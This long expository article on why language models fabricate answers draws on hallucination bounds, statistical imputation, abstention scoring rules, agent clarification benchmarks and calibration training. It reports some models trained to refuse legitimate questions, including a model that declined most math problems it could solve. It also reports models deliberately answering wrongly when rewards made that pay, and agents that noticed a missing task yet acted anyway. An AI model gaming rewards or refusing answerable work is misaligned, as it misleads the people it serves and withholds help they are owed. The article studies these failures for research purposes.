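The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is also strong, since the lack of a report is much stronger evidence against a major earthquake than against a shopkeeper's dislike of olives. Kalai and Vempala give a version of the theorem that allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely as the average, but the term for the ratio of facts to falsehoods grows by the same factor. For example, if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern and may hallucinate less.

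### From generating statements to judging them

OpenAI's 2025 paper, by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, has a more general argument that also covers prompts and other kinds of error. It relates generating valid statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a judge in this test: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Without prompts, the main result is

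error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The calibration term δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to statements above the threshold.

To see where the 2 comes from, first suppose the model accepts an error as valid. It must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model therefore generates the error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

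When a model rejects valid statements, those statements are twice as common in the source as in the test, because half of the test consists of errors. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as the source does. The valid ones can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest has to go to errors.

We can expect δ to be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. If the model put too little total probability on the statements above the threshold, scaling up all of those probabilities would lower its training loss, so training that has reached a minimum should already have made this correction. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than full calibration because it involves only one threshold.

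For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the paper gives a version in which "I don't know" is always a valid response. Each person's birthday is a random date, and the training text either gives the correct one or says "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With 364 wrong dates for each person and at least 99% probability,

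error rate ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the second and third terms add up to about 0.02, so a calibrated model would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

A calibrated model can still invent dates even if its training text contains many admissions of ignorance, because it learns how often writers say "I don't know", which depends on what the writers knew. If writers give a date 80% of the time and say "I don't know" the other 20%, the model will do the same for a person it has never read about, so it will invent a date 80% of the time. To avoid this, it would have to abstain based on its own knowledge rather than the writers'. Kalai and colleagues (2026) also argue that the pressure to hallucinate remains even when the training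 text has no errors and plenty of abstentions.

The theorem leaves out much of what happens in a conversation. It assumes that each question comes up as often in use as in the training text and that each fact has only one wording. It also doesn't cover cases where the right answer depends on something the user hasn't said. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about cellphones.

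### Counting single appearances in practice

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50%.

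A hallucination rate of only 50% when every record appears once is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But it means the single-appearance rate can't be used to forecast the error rate. Miao and Kearns looked for fixed coefficients to convert one rate into the other, and they treat the relationship as qualitative because the coefficients varied so much between models and datasets.

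They then fine-tuned small versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on made-up biographies with details such as a birth date, college and employer. Again, models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once.

If calibration forces a model to invent facts, a less calibrated model might invent fewer. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, with a single-appearance rate of about 28%, hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on questions about specific details of a named person stayed about where it had been before the repetition, though it would have kept improving without the repetition.

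The method was less successful with GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages made little or no difference in any model. These results fit the mathematics, since more miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate but doesn't guarantee a lower actual rate.

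Even the 40% reduction might not help a user who asks about a particular person, because Miao and Kearns measured hallucination without specifying whom the models should write about. When the subject is left open, repetition makes a model more likely to write about the repeated people, whose details it has learned well, and so less likely to invent details about others.

### What happens without calibration

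Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that isn't in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, all the training statements are true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse is almost always true.

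Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of possible statements that the model hasn't seen. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. With probability at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

If K/|U| is one in a million and ε is 1%, at least 99.99% of the innovation consists of falsehoods, however the model distributes its guesses. If it spreads them over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it puts them all on one, that statement is almost certainly false.

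Miscalibration therefore helps only if it makes the model produce fewer new statements. A model that always invented facts would be badly miscalibrated, so Kalai and Vempala's bound would be close to useless for it, but nearly everything it stated would be false.

Das and Srivastava also derive a bound from the missing mass without the original assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies. This bound is much weaker because it divides the missing mass by K + 1. With a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, it guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least about 0.00002%. The bound based on the innovation rate is much more informative, and developers can measure that rate if they have the training data.

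The close link between innovation and hallucination depends on defining a fact as anything the source could produce, an unusual definition that Das and Srivastava state openly. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. The result also requires that the model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, so it doesn't apply to a sum the model has never seen but works out correctly. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether statements are true could let a model innovate with fewer hallucinations.

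In their experiment, they trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of rejected texts closely followed the innovation rate, but the experiment didn't test factual accuracy, because a text can pass as a review and still be false.

### Can a model that abstains avoid fabrication?

A system that is free to abstain can avoid fabrication without contradicting any of these theorems. A model that gives every birthday it saw in training and answers "I don't know" to all other questions about birthdays makes no errors. If the missing mass is 20% and the source always gives a date, the calibration term δ is 0.2, because the model abstains on 20% of the questions. The lower bound is then 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, before the smaller corrections.

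Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". This concerns only generative calibration. The model that abstains on unseen birthdays is poorly calibrated in this sense because it says "I don't know" more often than the people who wrote its training text. It could still report its confidence perfectly, and its abstentions are consistent with any confidence threshold above 1 in 365.

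Some scientists and journalists have nevertheless argued that hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI's paper gives a counterexample, a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and says "I don't know" to everything else. In a December 2025 talk about the paper, Vempala said that training after the first stage could in principle eliminate hallucination. In its post about the paper, OpenAI also says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

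The database program shows that avoiding errors is logically possible, but it does little to show that a useful chatbot could do the same, because it avoids errors by answering very few questions. OpenAI's paper also cites work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas on a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

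A real model also has to detect which facts it lacks, and it can err in both directions. Suppose that 20% of questions concern facts a model has never seen, and that it abstains on 90% of those but also on 5% of the questions it could answer. It will then fabricate answers to 2% of all questions and needlessly refuse another 4%. Abstaining more readily would reduce fabrications but increase needless refusals, unless the model also got better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

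## When to fill a gap, mark it, ask or decline

Statisticians seldom care whether any single imputed value is right, because the goal of multiple imputation, as van Buuren explains, is a good estimate of something about a population. A chatbot's user usually wants the single value. If a growth study imputes 62 kg for a boy who weighs 75 kg, the average weight hardly changes, but a doctor who calculates a dose from the 62 in his file will get the wrong dose.

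The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) makes a similar distinction in its *Statistical Standards*, which require staff to impute the key variables in many of its datasets. But where a collection covers every institution, NCES warns that imputation may be inappropriate if someone will look at individual schools, universities or libraries. Someone who asks a chatbot for one person's birthday is also looking at an individual case.

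### When the maker and the user assume different things

Rubin intended one organization to fill in a database's missing values and other people to analyze it, but this arrangement can fail even if both sides do sensible work. According to *Historic overview*, the statistician Robert Fay produced examples in 1992 in which multiple imputation systematically understated the true covariance, a measure of how strongly two variables move together. Meng (1994), in *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input*, replied that Fay's imputation models had left out relationships that the later analysis needed, a mismatch Meng called "uncongenial".

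Suppose the staff of a growth study fill in missing weights using only each child's sex. Later, a researcher uses the completed data to test whether children who play more sport weigh less. If half of the weights were missing at random, and boys and girls play the same amount of sport, the imputed half will show no relationship between sport and weight, so the estimated effect of sport will be about half its true size. The imputed weights were fine for comparing boys with girls, which may be all the staff planned to do.

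Xie and Meng (2017), in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, point out that nobody can clean or complete a dataset without making assumptions, and that users of most large datasets can't trace them. As a simple safeguard, they suggest doubling the variance, which makes an interval about 1.4 times as wide. However, they assume that the imputer's own model is roughly valid, which is often doubtful for a language model.

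A chatbot can cause the same problem. If asked for the average income in each of 50 villages, it may fill in figures close to the regional average for the obscure ones. The list would be good enough for a rough total, but it would hide most of the difference between villages near a railway and those far from one. The model can't predict every use of its answer, so the user needs to know which figures it filled in.

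Meng also gives a reason to fill gaps. Imputers often have information that users can't get, and Meng finds that sensible imputations typically lead to better conclusions than users would reach from the incomplete data. Similarly, a language model has been trained on far more text about village incomes than most people who ask about them have read.

### How statistical offices mark what they fill in

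Statistical offices fill gaps in their data and mark the values they filled in. The NCES rule is that "all imputed values on a data file must be clearly identified as such". NCES also recommends a separate "flag" field for each variable, which names the imputation method and is never blank. This flag is a response indicator, R, that also records where the value came from.

The US Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C2* is worded more loosely. It requires written procedures for imputation but lists flags only as an example of what those procedures might include. The Bureau's *2022 SIPP* notice, about a survey of household income, nevertheless describes detailed flags that distinguish logical imputation (deducing a value from the person's other answers) from cold-deck imputation (taking it from an outside source, such as an older survey).

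Flags can also be too vague, and so can a chatbot's caveats. One flag in a 1993 US health survey covers both the amount of a person's Social Security or railroad retirement income and the number of months they received it. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the flag shows that at least one of the two was imputed, but not which. Similarly, a warning at the end of a chatbot's answer that "some details may be inaccurate" doesn't identify which details.

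A guess can also be marked while the values derived from it are not. The Census Bureau's *Imputation of Citizenship Status Shown in Data Files* reports that when the Bureau imputed someone's birthplace as the United States, it failed to flag their citizenship as imputed too. The files therefore understated how many people's citizenship was imputed. A chatbot makes the same mistake if it calls a birthday a guess and then states the age and star sign based on it as facts.

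Sometimes the flags exist but never reach the user. *Recovering The Item-Level Edit And Imputation Flags* describes the US manufacturing censuses from 1977 to 1997. Researchers had data for individual factories but not the flags, so they struggled to tell which figures the Census Bureau had changed or imputed. The flags had to be reconstructed from recovered files. Similarly, if a chatbot says an event "probably" happened on a certain date and a user copies only the date into a report, the report's readers can't tell that the chatbot had marked it as uncertain.

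In prose, a good mark tells the reader that the value is inferred, what it is inferred from, and how uncertain it is. For the unweighed boy, a chatbot could write, "Nobody weighed him. The other two boys averaged 62 kg, but he could easily be 10 kg lighter or heavier." The first sentence replaces R, and the second gives the method and likely error. A reader who knows that the boy is unusually tall can adjust the figure.

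Exact probabilities often sound odd in conversation. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination gives the example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. A less specific answer can work better. If a model knows only the season, "sometime in autumn" is more honest than "September 30" and more useful than "I don't know". The paper also notes that some users ignore warnings about low confidence, in which case it may be better to withhold the answer.

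### How confident a model should be before it answers

The same paper proposes a scoring rule for deciding when to withhold an answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only if its confidence is above t. The loss for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints a loss of 2 for t = 0.75, which seems to be a slip.)

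The rule also gives the confidence threshold for answering, which is L/(1 + L) if an error does L times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong date does less than 1/364 as much harm as the right one does good.

If errors carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and a model should always guess. Most of the benchmarks that developers compete on work this way. The OpenAI paper audited ten of them, including SWE-bench (a test of software repairs), Humanity's Last Exam and others from two popular leaderboards. Nine score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6,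 so a confidently invented answer could score higher than "I don't know".

The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In OpenAI's published SimpleQA results, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy alone, but if each error subtracts one point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and both models score worse under it than a model that declined every question, which would score zero. Assuming that neither model changed its answers, o4-mini would stay ahead only if the penalty were less than about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%.

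Kalai and colleagues (2026) want existing benchmarks to have "open rubric" versions, which state their penalties, because leaderboards rarely include tests made specifically for hallucination. Uptake has been mixed. *I-CALM* (2026) describes abstention as a capability that now has its own metrics and benchmarks, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow stated thresholds. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) examines four dominant benchmarks and finds that none gives credit for declining.

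Rewarding guesses can make sense when errors are easy to catch. *Generate but verify*, a post on a statistics blog, quotes Bob Carpenter, who can never remember the exact commands for drawing a graph but can check whether a chatbot's code is correct. An error does him little harm, so the threshold for answering should be low. Ignoring abstentions is easier to justify in a benchmark that runs tests on a program than in one made up of questions about obscure facts. OpenAI's paper concedes that the ideal penalty depends on the task and the user, and that its three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" ignore how serious an error is.

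### Four requests

No single threshold suits everything that people ask of a model. In the four cases below, a different statistical idea settles what to do.

| Request | What the model should do | Statistical idea |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist wants details of an invented town | Fill the gap | No true value exists |
| A homeowner wants a rough cost for a new kitchen | Fill the gap and give a range | Independent errors partly cancel in a total |
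| A lawyer wants a case that supports an argument | Look it up, and decline if the search fails | The user will rely on one particular value |
| An agent's instructions leave out a parameter | Look for it, then ask | Following up a missing answer is better than imputing it |

The novelist's town has no real population, so there is nothing to impute and no answer can be false. The novelist also knows that the model is inventing, so maker and user share assumptions. OpenAI's paper exempts fiction for much the same reason. But the exemption doesn't cover everything in a novel. If the book is set in Chicago in 1950 and the author asks what a tram ticket cost, the question has a true answer.

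The kitchen is closest to what imputation was designed for, because the homeowner cares about the total. Suppose there are 20 items, and the model guesses $500 for each with a standard deviation of $150. The total is $10,000. If the errors are independent, its standard deviation is 150 × √20, or about $670, and a 95% range runs from about $8,700 to $11,300. But all 20 guesses may rely on the same outdated prices. If that shared error has a standard deviation of $1,000, the combined figure is

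√(670² + 1,000²) ≈ $1,200

and the range widens to about $7,600 to $12,400. The model should state the range and the year its prices come from. If the homeowner has no reason to trust those prices, the wider bounds that Manski recommends may be more honest.

Leaving out an item that is hard to price, such as the plumbing, would be worse. The NCES standards point out that a total that omits missing values in effect imputes zero for each.

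A range doesn't help the lawyer, because a citation either identifies a real case that supports the argument or it doesn't. An invented citation can also look exactly like a real one. If a false citation does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should be at least 99% confident before giving one, and few models should rely on memory to meet that threshold. The model should search a legal database and check that the case supports the lawyer's argument. If it finds no such case, it should tell the lawyer, and it can still explain the legal principle or suggest search terms.

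*Generate but verify* suggests that a US health department report contained fake references because people generated text with a chatbot and nobody checked it. A search tool doesn't entirely remove the incentive to invent because, as OpenAI's paper observes, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search doesn't produce a confident answer.

### Asking before guessing

An agent can often obtain a missing parameter, just as a survey organization can often obtain a missing answer. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Census Imputation Factsheet* (2021), the Census Bureau first encourages a household to respond, visits if there is no response, consults records such as tax returns, and then asks a neighbor or landlord. It imputes data only after trying all of these steps. The equivalent for an agent is to read the instructions, search the available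 files and ask the user before filling in a value.

Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on its cost. Suppose that asking costs c points and always leads to the right answer, so that it is worth 1 − c. This is more than a guess is worth if

c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

where p is again the probability that the guess is right and L the loss from an error. Take an agent that is 90% sure. If an error would cost 9 points, it should ask whenever c is below 1. If an error would cost nothing, it should ask only when c is below 0.1.

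OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks a clarifying question above confident information that may be wrong. In recent tests, though, agents seldom asked. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. The researchers combined five recent models with four "harnesses", the programs that manage a model's context and tools. On the incomplete versions, agents asked for information in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three.

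| Instructions | Finished the task | Finished it and obeyed every constraint | Estimate if the agents' requests had been met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody replied to the agents' requests. For the last column, the team replaced each run that contained a request with the same system's average result on the complete version. Asking would have helped most when the goal was missing, perhaps because an agent easily notices that it doesn't know what to produce.

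The last row is more worrying because the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but broke an unstated rule every time. Counting this as a failure is harsh, since an agent can't obey a restriction it has never seen. Still, the agents in effect made the closed-world assumption, treating anything the instructions didn't forbid as allowed. The small gain in the last column suggests they asked in only about 4 or 5% of these runs. A user who looked only at the finished work would see no sign that the instructions were incomplete.

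Agents that notice a gap don't always ask about it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description of a task with "xxxx" and let models either act or ask a question. In some responses, the model stated that the task was missing, which is the information a response indicator carries in statistics, and then acted anyway.

The timing of a question matters too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from agents' instructions and supplied it at a fixed point during the work. For a set of short tasks that involve using software tools, the table gives the share that models solved at least once in three attempts.

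| When the missing information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learns its goal late has already built the wrong thing. In an example from Gulati and colleagues, an agent spends 30 steps on a table of calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Late clarification can still help, though. On a set of software repairs, learning about a constraint after 90% of the work raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.68. The paper's conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is therefore too strong, and the differences it reports for goals are tiny and come from small samples.

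In a separate test, the same team let three models from late 2025 ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%, which is late for a question about the goal. Survey organizations follow up with non-respondents before they analyze the data, and an agent should similarly clarify its goal before it starts.

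### The cost of too much caution

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". Every task in the test had something missing, but some of the gaps were harmless, and asking about those wastes the user's time. *LHAW* (2026), the benchmark that supplied the tasks, therefore measures how much an agent's performance improves per question, as well as how often it asks.

Declining too often has a cost as well, which the scoring rule ignores because it gives every "I don't know" zero points. If an unhelpful refusal costs the user a points, the threshold for answering falls to

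(L − a)/(1 + L)

With L = 3 and a = 0.5, it drops from 75% to 62.5%.

*CalibraRL* (2026) provides some evidence of unnecessary refusals. It checked a model's other attempts at questions to which the model had responded "I don't know." Those attempts hadn't always failed, so the model may have been able to answer some of the questions. But many of the model's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, so it was overconfident on other questions.

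Caveats stop being useful if every answer has one. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. If all 100 carry the same warning, a user has to check every one to find the errors, because the warning doesn't distinguish one answer from another, just as a column of R with the same entry in every row doesn't distinguish one row from another. If the chatbot marks only 15 answers, and these include 8 of the errors, the user can check those 15 and miss only 2.

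A refusal also withholds any relevant information the model has. The homeowner who gets "I don't know" still has to set a kitchen budget, and will probably base it on less information than the model had. The lawyer who gets no citation, by contrast, can still search a database.

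## Training models not to fabricate with confidence

Whether a model guesses, asks or declines depends largely on how developers train it after it has learned to predict text. This later training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers that people or other models have written. Fine-tuning can teach a model to fabricate. Suppose an annotator knows when an obscure dissertation was finished and writes "2001" as the answer to a training question. A model that has never read the date can learn it from this example, but it can also learn to answer such questions with a specific year, even for dissertations whose dates it doesn't know.

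The annotator had observed the date but the model hadn't, so the response indicator R would be 1 for the annotator and 0 for the model. The training example includes neither value, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the date whether or not the model had observed it.

### Teaching a model facts it lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that is now old. They first had to find out which facts the model knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they collected its likeliest answer and 16 random ones. If none of the 170 answers was right, they labelled the fact "unknown". Asked where Benedict is, for instance, the model named states such as Louisiana and Texas but never Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts were unknown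 by this test. (A lucky guess would make a fact count as known, so the true share may be higher.)

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the team stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, at the point where accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and its accuracy on new questions was lower the more unknown facts it had learned. A simple formula fitted the results well:

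accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, as shares of the training set, and accuracy is in percent. Accuracy fell most when the training set contained only unknown facts. After 50 passes, the model correctly answered only 56% of the test questions on facts it had originally known best, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to produce answers with no basis in its knowledge.

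Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that invented answers come from a "blind guess" the model learns during fine-tuning. The model can't match each unfamiliar training question to its answer, but it can reduce its training error by learning which answers are common among such questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's answers approached the distribution of correct answers to its unfamiliar training questions.

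This is imputation from a pool of donors, much like the Census Bureau's hot deck, so developers can choose what goes into the pool. When Kang and colleagues changed the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, its abstentions no longer depended on familiarity, which shows that the labels helped only if they matched gaps in the model's knowledge.

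### Labels for ignorance

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had already built training data of this kind. They compared a model's answer to each training question with the correct one, then added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the two matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't. "I am unsure" works like a statistical office's imputation flag, which marks a value but leaves it in place. But the model still learns to write a fact it didn't know. In another variant, "I don't know" replaces the answer.

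A third variant samples ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, the same settings that van Buuren later used. It then measures the entropy of the answers and labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". This doesn't require comparing the answers with the correct one, but if the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the question gets the label "I am sure".

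The results were good but uneven. The team scored models on how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On exam subjects absent from its training, LLaMA-13B scored 77 with the labels and 67 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on another test, LLaMA-7B scored 75 with the labels and 78 without them.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the unknown answers, which made up half of their training set, with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model still answered rose from 43% to 62%, and it no longer fell with longer training. However, the model answered only 59% of the questions. Over the whole test, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct answers from 43% to about 36%.

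Models trained to say "I don't know" can decline many questions they could have answered. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, using "I don't know" as the target answer whenever all 256 attempts at a question had failed. The trained model then declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83% of the set.

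### What later work changed

Gekhman's finding has held up, but the explanation has changed. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the finding in three open models. In the model they describe in most detail, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts.

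They then tested whether the model had learned to guess by teaching it the countries of thousands of made-up places. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should do about the same harm. With 10,000 new places, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points for the realistic names and 2.1 for the identifiers. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the realistic names and never by more than 4 for the identifiers. Names that mixed the two styles caused drops between those two.

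Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to put Milan there too.

This doesn't refute the blind guess, because the studies measured different errors. Kaplan and Gekhman counted wrong answers to questions the model could previously answer, while Kang looked at questions it could never answer. A model can have both problems. In missing-data terms, interference damages observed values, and the blind guess determines what fills in the missing ones.

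Kaplan and colleagues also reduced interference by penalizing the model for drifting from the output probabilities of a frozen copy saved early in training. Accuracy on known facts then fell by only about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the same method reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. The method preserves existing knowledge but doesn't teach the model to decline to answer.

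### Paying for abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Wei and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. As with benchmark scores, if a wrong answer loses λ points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% in their scheme, where λ = 1.

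Kang and colleagues showed in 2024 that such rewards determine how a model handles unfamiliar questions. They gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scores 2 × ¼ − 3 × ¾ = −1.75 on average. Models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and increasingly abstained when it scored 0.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and tested it on four, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives the averages.

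| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

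The last two rows show that giving abstention a neutral score reduced correct answers by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 28.9 points. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about 0.27 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The model trained this way declined to answer 84.5% of a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. It also solved slightly more of the school mathematics problems than the original model, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

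### Paying for honest probabilities

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to judge forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out as

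p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only at q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time averages a reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, and 0.27 if it states 90%. The first term then rewards it for choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared penalty alone, an honest answer given with 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Replacing the square with a logarithm, another common way to score forecasts, can also make deliberate errors score higher than honest answers, even if correct answers still earn a point. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberate error.

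Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that combine facts from two paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
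| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model with 63% accuracy would have an error of 0.37 if it always gave 100% confidence. The confidence reward almost eliminated the error on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It halved the error on the other tasks, but a typical gap of 21 points is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another, so its confidences added up to more than 100%.

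Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared a wider range of rewards. In their experiments, models did learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose when the reward made that profitable. They also show that the confidence rewards and the abstention penalties belong to the same family. Imagine that an examiner secretly draws a threshold t, and that the model's answer counts only if its stated confidence q is above t. A correct answer then earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). If low thresholds are more common, with density 2(1 − t), the average scores are

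correct: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

which is exactly Damani's reward. A model that reports an honest probability is therefore prepared for any threshold.

Other densities also reward honesty but penalize mistakes differently. One such reward gives q points for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. For a model that is right 70% of the time, claiming 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13 points, while claiming 50% lowers it by 0.05. The Brier version deducts 0.04 in both cases. In the experiments, models tended to err on the side with the lower penalty. A developer who is more worried about overconfidence than underconfidence could choose the uneven reward.

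### Refusing everything, or nothing

A reward with the right threshold can still produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model gains 1 point for each correct answer, loses 3 for each error, and scores 0 for refusing. It answers 30 easy questions with 95% accuracy and 70 hard ones with 10% accuracy. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which scores about 24 points, while answering everything scores about −158. If the model drifts from answering everything to refusing everything, its reward rises from about −158 to 0, and its developers may think training is going well.

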